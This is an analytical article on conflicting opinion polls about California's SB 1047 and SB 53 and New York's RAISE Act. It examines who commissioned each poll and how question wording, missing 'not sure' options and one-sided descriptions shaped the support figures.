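# Rival Opinion Polls in the California and New York Debates over Frontier AI Bills

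## The bills and the polls taken on them

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that puts safety duties on the developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. In 2024 and 2025, the California legislature passed two, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and the New York legislature passed a third, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Congress had passed nothing comparable, and many of the leading AI companies are in California, so a California law would have reached well beyond the state. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described SB 1047 as effectively a national standard.

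Both sides in these debates cited opinion polls that seemed to contradict each other. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote both California bills, claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047 in a California State Senate press release in late August 2024. Around the same time, the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting a poll in which 46% opposed the bill and 28% supported it.

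### What the bills required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* describes it as aimed at companies that spend $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one. Training the model also had to take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The American Prospect noted at the time that $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model. A covered developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", and from 2026 hire an outside auditor every year. Critical harms meant disasters, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or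 imminently threatened public safety, if the developer had ignored its safety plan or the plan fell short of industry best practice. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

The text of SB 1047 changed while pollsters were asking about it. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. On 15 August, after advice from AI companies, Wiener amended it, removing, among other things, a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, which the blogger Zvi reprinted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom described the bill as requiring developers, and the companies renting them computing power, to put "certain safeguards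 and policies in place to prevent catastrophic harm".

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, grew out of that veto. Newsom asked a group of academics for recommendations, Wiener drew on their report for the new bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law mainly requires disclosure. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) summarizes its provisions. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they have built national, international and industry standards into their safety practice. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. Large developers are those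 with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and smaller companies that train models above it must publish only basic facts about each new release.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53, but the version that State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores got through the legislature in June 2025 looked more like SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, forbade them to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year. The agreed amendments dropped the prohibition, adopted California's revenue and computing thresholds, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Some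 provisions stayed tougher than California's. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores pointed to a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and to a new enforcement office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers.

### Who paid for the polls

Polls conflicted most sharply over SB 1047, and most of those polls came from organisations with a stake in the results. In California, an organisation that commissions a poll may also be a sponsor of the bill, meaning an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and helps its author. In New York, the sponsor is the legislator who carries the bill. SB 1047's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI; the California branch of Economic Security Project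 Action, an advocacy group; and Encode, a youth group that campaigns on technology.

In May 2024, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the first of the major polls from David Binder Research, a firm that works for political campaigns and advocacy groups. The firm's memo on the results, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), does not name the client, but The American Prospect reported the connection.

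Economic Security Project Action bought questions on a national YouGov survey in September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. Its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), discloses that the group co-sponsored the bill and commissioned the poll. The 80% is the share who wanted Newsom to sign, on a question that offered no "not sure" answer. In the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78% of respondents supported the bill when asked directly whether they supported or opposed it.

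The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) did not sponsor SB 1047, but it was not neutral. Daniel Colson founded it to advocate oversight of AI, and polling is its main tool. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, its July 2024 release, ends with a note that gives the institute's core mission as demonstrating "that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI" and says it aims to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Because AIPI announces what its polls will demonstrate, readers have good reason to check its questions, which it published, but this is not a reason to discard the results. AIPI polled Californians again in early August, with the results in its *Poll*, and a third time later that month.

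In September AIPI ran another survey, and this time Colson wrote the questions with a critic of the bill, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, opposed SB 1047. Its pollster was Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports the results in a memo addressed to "interested parties", with the wording of the questions attached.

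### How to read the figures

A poll's topline is more useful than its press release because it gives the wording and overall result of every question, while a release is selective. AIPI's July release reported that 59% of respondents supported SB 1047 and that 52% wanted Newsom to sign it. The fifteen-question topline, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), also includes a question that AIPI left out of the release, on whether state legislators should vote for the bill. On that question, 47% said they should, 15% said they should not, and 38% were unsure. David Binder Research's memo is only a summary. It includes the description of the proposal that respondents heard but gives no figure for opposition.

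A support figure is the percentage of all respondents, including the undecided, who say they support a bill. Net support is that percentage minus the percentage opposed. Support can rise while net support barely changes. Between AIPI's July and early August polls, support rose from 59% to 65% and opposition rose from 20% to 25%, so net support went from 39 points to 40. Fewer respondents were undecided, and the additional opinions split almost evenly between support and opposition.

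The polls also differed in whom they interviewed. Likely voters are respondents whom the pollster judges likely to vote in the next election, based on their voting history or their own report. David Binder Research used both, selecting people by their record in the voter file and then asking whether they meant to vote in November 2024. Rosenblatt also described the Chamber's respondents as likely voters but didn't explain how Bold Decision chose them. YouGov interviewed registered voters, a wider group, across the whole United States, so its 78% does not measure California opinion. The makeup of AIPI's July sample is less clear, because the topline refers to "California respondents" while the press release calls the same thousand people "California voters".

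AIPI and YouGov drew their respondents from online panels, which are pools of volunteers who answer web surveys. A sample of these volunteers rarely matches the electorate, so the pollster weights the answers. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of voters, each graduate's answer counts as two-thirds of a response. AIPI weighted its July sample by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and how engaged people were with the survey. YouGov's weights ranged from 0.35 to 3.5, so some respondents counted ten times as much as others. David Binder Research instead contacted people from the voter file by landline, mobile phone, email and text message, and interviewed them in English or Spanish.

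The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample, the standard formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number who responded. If a pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would land within that distance of their common average. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters usually quote that worst case. For the Chamber's 1,005 respondents, it is 3.09 points, which matches the figure Rosenblatt reported. AIPI's July poll had almost the same number of respondents but a margin of 5.2 points, presumably because AIPI allowed for its weighting. Weighting makes results less precise, as if the sample were smaller, which statisticians call the design effect.

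A small margin of error does not show that a poll is accurate. YouGov warned in its results for Economic Security Project Action that the margin excludes errors that do not come from sampling, including the possibility that people who join panels or choose to answer a given survey differ from those who do not. The margin also excludes any effect of the question's wording, so a pollster could ask a perfect random sample a slanted question and still report plus or minus three points.

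### The results side by side

The table below lists the main polls on SB 1047 in chronological order. All dates are in 2024, and a dash means the row's source gives no figure.

| Field dates | Commissioner | Pollster | Sample size | Population | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | 800 | California likely voters | 77% | – | – |
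| 9 July | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 | California respondents | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | AIPI | 1,000 | California voters | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision, Rosenblatt | 1,005 | California likely voters | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| Released late August | AIPI | AIPI, reported in The American Prospect | – | Californians | 70% | – | – |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 1,136 | US registered voters | 78% | 12% | +66 |
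| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | AIPI | 1,018 | California likely voters | 62% | 25% | +37 |

Each group that commissioned a poll got the result it would have wanted. The bill's sponsors got the highest support figures, AIPI got comfortable majorities, and the Chamber got the only poll in which opponents outnumbered supporters. After the veto, an opinion piece in The Guardian cited six statewide polls with strong majorities for SB 1047. The writer favoured the bill but conceded that groups sympathetic to it had commissioned or conducted all six, which let opponents dismiss them as biased.

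Some polls came from outside the sympathetic groups. USC Today reported a University of Southern California poll in which 56.9% of California voters supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it. The Latino Community Foundation surveyed the state's Latino voters with the firm BSP Research, and its *New Poll Shows Economic Issues as Top Concern for California Latino Voters* (2024) reported strong support for regulating AI. Economic Security Project Action reported 75% support for SB 1047 itself in that survey.

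In little more than three months, polls of Californians found support for the same bill at 77% in May, 59% in July, 65% in the first days of August, 28% a week later and 70% by the end of that month. The August drop is the hardest to explain as a change of mind. AIPI finished interviewing on 5 August and Bold Decision started on 9 August, yet support was 37 points lower in the second poll. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because even at the limits of the two margins of error, AIPI's figure could have been no lower than 60% and Bold Decision's no higher than 31%.

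## How question wording changes answers about an unfamiliar bill

A poll is a poor measure of existing opinion when it asks about a technical bill that many respondents first heard of from the pollster. News reports usually treat poll answers as opinions that people already held, which is close enough for a question about a sitting president.

### From question to answer

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman set out an influential alternative in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people don't have ready-made opinions as detailed as survey questions require. Instead, people have a stock of "considerations", which are reasons for leaning one way or the other. Zaller and Feldman assumed that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that they answer a question by averaging the ones that come to mind. They also assumed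 that which ones come to mind is partly a matter of chance, though anything a person has thought about recently is more likely to.

The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski, on whose work Zaller and Feldman drew, divided answering a question into four steps, and wording can affect each one. When a pollster calls a Californian who has never heard of SB 1047, she must first decide what the issue is. She has only the pollster's description to go on, so she may see the bill as a defence against biological attacks or as a burden on software companies. She then searches her memory. She remembers nothing about SB 1047, but words in the description remind her of other things, such as a film about rogue machines, a cousin who works in tech, or her general view of politicians in Sacramento. Next, she combines these with the reasons given in the description. Finally, she chooses the closest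 answer offered, and if "not sure" is not an option, she will probably pick a side.

A simple model can show why answers about unfamiliar bills are so sensitive to wording. Each reason in favour counts as +1, each reason against counts as −1, and people support the bill if their average is positive and oppose it if it is negative. In an invented example, someone who has followed the debate has five reasons to oppose the bill and one to support it, for an average of −4/6. If the pollster adds two favourable reasons, the average moves to −2/8, and the person still opposes the bill. Someone whose only relevant thought is a vague dislike of regulation starts at −1, and the same two reasons raise the average to +1/3, so that person now supports the bill. Two unfavourable reasons would likewise turn a vague liking for regulation into opposition. The model implies that the fewer considerations people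 bring to a question, the more the question's own content affects their answers.

Zaller developed the idea in a book published the same year, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He added that people resist an argument that clashes with their values only if they know enough to notice the clash. On well-known issues, party leaders and news coverage supply that knowledge. Someone hearing about an obscure bill for the first time may lack it and so accept a supporter's description in one poll and an opponent's in another.

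Zaller and Feldman tested their model on a 1987 pilot survey. Interviewers asked 457 people about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and questioned 360 people in a second round a month later. A random half talked through the ideas in each question before answering it, and about three quarters of them showed some ambivalence on each issue. The other half answered first and then reported what had gone through their minds. These thoughts matched their answers closely, with correlations averaging 0.70 within each round. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman conceded that the correlations did not prove the thoughts caused the answers. People may partly have been justifying an answer they had just given.

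Zaller and Feldman's model had two main rivals. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on political issues and choose among the answers almost at random. Other researchers held that people do have stable attitudes, which survey questions measure badly. Both were trying to explain why only about half of people gave the same answer when interviewers asked them the same question six months apart. Random answering should pull rival polls on one bill towards an even split. Stable attitudes should keep the results fairly close together, however the bill is described. Only under Zaller and Feldman's model would we expect support to rise and fall with the description.

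### Opinions on a law that did not exist

George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, showed that people readily give opinions on laws they know nothing about. Around 1980, he and his colleagues asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up, should be repealed. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine article that retold the story. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions" and blamed social pressure.

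Answers about an unfamiliar bill need not be random. According to HuffPost, the researchers concluded that some people feel obliged to answer and form an opinion on the spot, taking cues from the question's wording. A person who knows nothing about the Public Affairs Act can still have feelings about repealing laws, or about whatever "public affairs" brings to mind.

Bishop's interviewers had accepted "don't know" if a respondent volunteered it but had not offered it. He and his colleagues then tried a version with a third option, "haven't thought much about this issue". In one experiment, the share with an opinion on the fictitious act dropped from 24% to 4%. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many of the classic American experiments on question wording in the 1970s, did something similar with real but obscure bills on monetary control and agricultural trade. About a third of people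 gave an opinion when the question had no explicit no-opinion option, and around one in ten did when it had one.

Removing the "not sure" option can raise measured support without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60% support a bill, 20% oppose it and 20% are unsure. If the pollster drops "not sure" and the unsure respondents split in the same proportions as everyone else, the result becomes 75% to 25%. Support rises by 15 points and net support by 10. The question behind Economic Security Project Action's 80% figure, on whether Newsom should sign SB 1047, had no "not sure" option.

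Polls on an obscure bill can still be informative despite Bishop's experiment. SB 1047 was real, and a respondent who heard an accurate account of its provisions could sensibly approve or disapprove of them. The answer is evidence of how people react to that account, but a campaign misleads when it presents the answer as an opinion that voters already held about the bill.

### Loaded words, question order and the pull of "agree"

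Changing a single verb in a question can change people's answers. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg had interviewers ask some people, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and ask others the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Forbidding a speech and not allowing it are the same thing, yet 75% would "not allow" such speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Schuman and Presser found the gap again in the 1970s. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) point to 36 replications in ten countries and seven languages, all with the same effect.

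Silber and colleagues repeated a subtler experiment by Schuman and Presser. In the original 1974 telephone survey, 65.8% of Americans said that a person who opposed all religion should "be allowed to speak" in their town. When the question asked whether the person should "be allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber and colleagues put the two versions to 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. The word "freedom" raised approval in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The effect appeared only where people valued freedom especially highly. A loaded word therefore seems to work by reminding respondents of a value they already hold, and "safety" and "innovation" could both do this in a question about an AI bill.

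Earlier questions in a poll can sway answers, just as loaded words can. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the country to send news home, but the figure was 73% among those first asked whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. Having just asked for fair treatment for American reporters, they found it harder to deny it to communist ones. A gap that large is not typical. When researchers repeated the experiment in 36 samples, the effect was clear in the pooled data but statistically significant in only 36% of the samples. Order effects are also easy to miss. A pollster can ask about AI disasters for five minutes before bringing up a bill, and readers won't know if the press release quotes only the last question.

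People also tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and nearly 60% did. They gave another group the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% agreed. Survey researchers therefore prefer asking people to choose between two positions over asking whether they agree or disagree with one.

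### One argument or two

A poll question about a bill usually includes reasons for or against it, and these can change answers more than any single word. In an example from Stanley Payne's *The Art of Asking Questions* (1951), 63% of respondents said that most manufacturers could arrange their work to avoid layoffs in slack periods. Only 35% said so when the question added "or do you think layoffs are unavoidable?" The added clause stated the opposing position but gave no evidence for it. Schuman and Presser later found that adding only "or oppose" to the end of a question changes answers little. Answers shift when the question gives people an actual reason to say no.

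In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to arguments from one side or both. Participants read about a plan to limit urban growth, or about whether to let a hate group hold a rally. A strong argument on its own shifted opinion considerably. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out, leaving people near the position of those who had read no argument. Weak arguments did little, and a weak argument set against a strong one could backfire. *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2023) cites Chong and Druckman among several researchers who found that people shift towards whatever frame they have just seen.

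Chong and Druckman's results suggest that a poll question can look balanced and still tilt the answers. A pollster can give each side a sentence but pair one side's best argument with the other's worst, so who picks the arguments matters as much as how many there are.

Opposing arguments may matter for AI as well. The research group AI Impacts showed several hundred people arguments that AI is dangerous and asked for their reactions. In a comment on the group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a reader said that adding counterarguments had "so dramatically" reversed the direction of the effect. The poll was quick and informal, and it measured opinions about risk, not about a law.

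Campaigns over ballot measures show how counterarguments can change opinion outside an experiment. In September 2012, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% of California voters in favour of Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically engineered food, and 25% against. Food and agricultural companies spent around $45 million opposing it, and it lost in November with about 49% of the vote. Polled support for ballot measures often exceeds the eventual vote. Early questions tend to describe a proposal's purpose before opponents have advertised its drawbacks, and voters who are still unsure on election day lean towards "no" because that keeps the law as it is. Opponents of a bill that polls well can reasonably cite this history, but SB 1047 never went before the voters, so its polls can't be checked against a result.

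### Experiments on AI policy

Most of the classic experiments are decades old and are not about technology. In a few recent experiments, researchers randomised what people heard about AI before asking them what government should do about it.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read a short text on how AI can help the environment, for example by saving energy in buildings. Two read about the electricity AI uses and the resulting emissions. In each pair, one text attributed the message to a scientist and the other to a journalist. The fifth group read nothing. All five groups then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100.

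The texts had a large effect on what people believed. On a similar scale, from certainty that AI would harm the environment to certainty that it would help, the group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable texts raised that average by 20.5 points and the unfavourable texts lowered it by 29.4. Support for regulation moved much less. From a baseline of 41.7, it rose by 5.4 points among people who read the unfavourable texts and fell by 4.2 among those who read the favourable ones, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

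Brodeur and colleagues found a bigger shift on government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI, where the favourable texts raised support by 15.4 points. The researchers suggest that this was because those texts praised AI's ability to save energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies were for, while the unfavourable texts dealt with AI in general. If so, information shifts opinion on a policy most when it bears directly on that policy. A poll question that describes a bill and then asks about it is as direct as possible, so the subsidy result is probably the better guide to the effect of a slanted description. Neither result can easily be converted into percentages for and against a bill.

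The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to a poll about a bill. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, chose between them, and rated each one. The researchers randomly and independently varied whether the purpose was to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms were drawing up the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let them separate the effect of the stated purpose from the effects of the other two features.

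An experiment like this tests policy as well as wording, since a rule meant to promote innovation differs from one meant to protect people. The distinction between policy and wording is less clear with a real bill. SB 1047's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and a pollster describing it in one sentence could accurately have put either purpose first.

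Some changes of wording have little effect on the results. In April 2023 YouGov split American respondents into three groups and asked them about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among those given no background, 61% among those who heard the case for a pause, and 60% among those who heard both sides. The arguments may have added so little because the word "pause" already explains the proposal, whereas the name "SB 1047" does not tell people what the bill would do.

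The alternative offered in a poll question can affect answers more than the arguments do. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters across the country about local data centres for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When the alternative to a ban was allowing data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative included guardrails such as safety requirements and worker retraining. The description of the ban was the same both times. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each cite an accurate figure from this survey.

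The same survey asked about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The AI Policy Institute took this as a sign that support survives changes in wording. The results partly support that reading, because a majority favored oversight every time. But the 19-point range is wide, and the questions differed in substance as well as phrasing, so it is hard to say how much of the range comes from wording. The survey's highest figures, 82% to 86%, came from three agree-or-disagree statements about keeping AI under human control. Some of that agreement may come from people's general tendency to agree with survey statements. The statements also concerned an unusually frightening prospect, which would raise agreement in any format.

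### Predictions for the rival polls

If Zaller and Feldman are right, support for SB 1047 should have varied with the information in each poll question. It should have been highest when questions described only the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, and lowest when they dwelt on its costs or flaws. Questions with serious arguments from both sides should have produced support somewhere in between, though not necessarily halfway. If people were already worried about AI, or if one side had the better argument, a fair question would still produce a clear majority.

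AIPI's poll of early August 2024 and the California Chamber of Commerce's poll a week later were 37 points apart on support for the bill. One word made a difference of 6 points in the "freedom" experiment, one verb made a difference of 21 in Rugg's, and one clause made a difference of 28 in Payne's. The question about communist reporters came close to the gap between the polls, at 36 points, but none of these experiments matched it. Wording could still account for the whole gap, because a description several sentences long contains many such choices, and they can all push answers in the same direction.

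The pollster, the sample and the answer choices often changed along with the wording, so the polls were not a randomised experiment. Comparisons between questions from the same pollster are the most informative because more of the method stays constant. The prediction could also fail. If two-sided questions found as much support as questions that gave only the case for the bill, then leaving out the opponents' arguments could not explain the high figures, and the Chamber's poll would need explaining instead. If support collapsed as soon as respondents heard any objection, the opponents would have been right that one-sided questions produced the high figures.

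## Polls that described only the bill's safety duties

The two highest support figures for SB 1047, 77% and 78%, came from polls that described the bill in almost the same words. Both descriptions covered what AI developers would have to do and which disasters this was meant to prevent, but omitted what the bill might cost, who opposed it and why.

### The wording of the May poll

David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters in May 2024, the week the state Senate passed the bill. The firm described a "proposal" in three sentences that did not give a bill number or name an author.

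The first sentence said that California companies would have to "test for safety risks before releasing" their AI systems. It described the duty as applying to companies developing the "next generation of most powerful AI systems", which is a fair plain-English version of the bill's thresholds for spending and computing power. Two details were slightly inaccurate. SB 1047 covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and some of its duties began before training.

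The second sentence named three catastrophes that an AI system might be used to cause: disruption of the financial system, a shutdown of the power grid, and the creation of biological weapons. All three could fall under the bill's definition of critical harm if the damage was large enough. If testing showed that a system could be used in this way, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Because this duty depended on the test results, a respondent who opposed it would have to think that a company should be free to release a product without safeguards even when its own tests had shown that the product could help someone make a biological weapon.

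Respondents also heard from the start that the safeguards were reasonable, so they could not take a side in the dispute over how much the bill demanded of developers. In May, the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. Wiener changed this to "reasonable care" in August, and critics argued that even the weaker standard was too heavy a burden. Supporters replied that it did not demand certainty and that developers already owed this duty under existing law.

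The last sentence said that a company that failed to test or add safeguards could be "held accountable" by the state's Attorney General, which is a mild way to describe a lawsuit. The description also left out the yearly audits, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the new regulator that was still in the bill at that point. Not every omission made the bill look better, since the description also left out whistleblower protections, which would probably have been popular.

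### Support of 77%, then 82%

After hearing the description, 77% of respondents supported the proposal, and 55% of all respondents supported it strongly. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents. Net support was at least 54 points, even if everyone else was opposed.

The interviewers then gave respondents more information about the proposal's "core provisions", and support rose to 82%. This was a message test, a question campaigns use to see how people react to arguments or loaded descriptions and which points help them. The firm's memo doesn't reproduce the information, so readers can't tell which provisions changed people's answers or whether any were presented with a drawback. The 82% is therefore weaker evidence than the 77%, which came from a question whose wording anyone can check.

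Another result suggests that the description did not create all of the support. When asked whether they trusted technology companies that develop AI to focus adequately on safety, 66% of respondents said they did not, 25% said they did and 10% were unsure. Someone who already distrusts these companies has a reason to want mandatory tests, however a pollster describes the tests. But the memo doesn't give the order of the questions, so the description of the proposal may have come first and increased the distrust.

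The memo's opening overstates one result when it says that the "vast majority" of voters consider action by California a very high priority. In the poll, 61% called AI safety regulations a very important priority, and the figure reaches 86% only when it includes those who called them important rather than very important.

### The same description in a national poll

YouGov used the same three sentences in September, changing little more than "proposal" to "bill". The version that Economic Security Project Action published added an introduction saying that the California legislature had recently passed the bill and that it could have national effects because so many AI companies are in the state. Of the 1,136 registered voters surveyed, 54% strongly supported the bill, 24% somewhat supported it, 12% opposed it, and 10% were unsure.

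Wiener had amended the bill in the meantime, but the description was too general to reflect the changes. It now overstated the Attorney General's power to sue. Respondents heard that failing to test could be enough for a lawsuit, whereas the final bill tied lawsuits to actual or imminent harm.

YouGov asked two more questions about whether Newsom should sign the bill. In the second, it mentioned that the bill would also create a publicly owned cloud computing centre, open to companies of all sizes and to academic researchers. Neither question had a "not sure" option.

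| Question | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 78% – 12% | 85% – 7% | 71% – 17% |
| Newsom should sign or reject it | 80% – 20% | 90% – 10% | 71% – 29% |
| Sign or reject it, given the computing centre as well | 72% – 28% | 85% – 15% | 59% – 41% |

The 80% in the group's headline is a slightly worse result for the bill than the 78%, because net support fell from 66 points to 60 once unsure respondents had to choose. The share in favour rose by only 2 points, while the share against rose by 8. If the unsure respondents had split like everyone else, about 87% of all respondents would have wanted Newsom to sign. Among Republicans, the share in favour did not rise at all. Perhaps people who are unsure about a new law prefer to leave things as they are when pressed, as undecided voters often do with ballot measures.

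Support fell more when the poll mentioned the computing centre, which was part of SB 1047. YouGov described the centre by its benefits, yet the share who wanted Newsom to sign dropped by 8 points overall and by 12 among Republicans, and the share who felt strongly that he should sign fell from 51% to 39%. More detail had raised support in the May poll, so the effect evidently depends on which details the pollster picks. Economic Security Project Action's full results include the question on the computing centre, but its shorter topline and its press release leave it out.

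The press release also overstated the May results. It said that 77% of California voters favoured "the bill", although the description had not identified a bill, and that "over two-thirds" distrusted technology companies, when the figure was 66%.

### What a national sample can show

YouGov's poll measured whether Americans in general liked the idea of the bill, a fair question about a law with national reach. But Newsom is accountable to Californians, and the published results have no breakdown by state.

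Support was 86% among people who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and 71% among those who had voted for Donald Trump. California favoured Biden by nearly two to one, and weighting the groups in that ratio gives a rough estimate of (2 × 86 + 71) / 3, or 81%. The country's political balance therefore does not seem to have inflated the result. However, the estimate assumes that Californians think like people elsewhere who vote the same way. They had a reason to see this bill differently, because opponents warned that it would drive investment and jobs out of California, while voters elsewhere could benefit from any gain in safety without bearing that loss.

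The national and California results were very close, although the polls were almost four months apart and one drew on the voter file while the other used an online panel. Overall support differed by one point, support among Democrats by three and among Republicans by two. Californians and other Americans may really have agreed. The results may also have matched because neither group heard anything about jobs or investment, so Californians had no prompt to think about what they in particular might lose. The match shows that this description reliably gets support in the high seventies, but it does not provide a second, independent measure of opinion on the bill, because a flaw in the wording would have affected both polls.

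The 75% support that Economic Security Project Action reported among California's Latino voters is harder to assess. It comes from Question 34 of a survey for the Latino Community Foundation (2024), which had no formal role in the bill. Two charitable funds paid for the survey, and interviewers questioned 902 voters by phone and online, in English or Spanish. The foundation's announcement doesn't mention SB 1047, and neither it nor the press release gives the wording of Question 34, so the question could have been one-sided or balanced. The answer choices are also uncertain. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reports that 56% of respondents called AI "just a new tool" and 44% called it a bad idea that would cost jobs, which leaves nobody undecided. If Question 34 also forced a choice, the 75% is not comparable with the 77% and 78%.

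### A fair summary, or safety without a price?

Supporters can defend the description as an accurate summary of the bill. Safety testing, safeguards against catastrophic misuse and enforcement by the Attorney General were central to SB 1047, and most of the errors were small. Newsom summarized the bill in similar terms in his veto message, and he had no motive to make it sound better than it was. Supporters can also point out that the bill's supposed drawbacks were mostly predictions. A pollster can describe what a law requires without repeating a forecast that companies will leave the state, especially a disputed one.

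Almost nobody opposes safety tests when their drawbacks go unmentioned. In YouGov's poll, only 7% strongly opposed the bill. Audits cost money, the risk of lawsuits may make companies more cautious about what they release, and developers who share their models freely worried about liability for what other people did with them. These burdens followed from the bill's own provisions, so a pollster could have mentioned them without forecasting effects on the California economy. Most of the bill's critics did not object to testing itself, but disputed whether this bill would make testing work, whether it put liability in the right place, and whether a state should set the rules at all. Someone who agreed with them on every point could still have supported the bill as the poll described it.

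Two other polls hint at how much the one-sided description mattered. In July, AIPI (2024) included arguments from both sides in its question and found 59% support and 20% opposition. The University of Southern California poll found 56.9% support and 14.7% opposition. The university ran it with two others in September and questioned 1,685 likely voters, according to *Katie Porter the early frontrunner for California governor* (Hetrick, 2024). Opposition in the university poll was less than 3 points higher than in YouGov's, but support was 21 points lower, and the share who took neither side was 28% instead of 10%. The polls differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it seems that the one-sided description mainly turned people with no opinion into supporters, and that few people were hostile to the bill to begin with. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size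 of the majority than on its existence. The 77% figure shows that Californians liked the bill's purpose and main duties, but it overstates how many had weighed the bill and wanted it.

### The same approach in 2026

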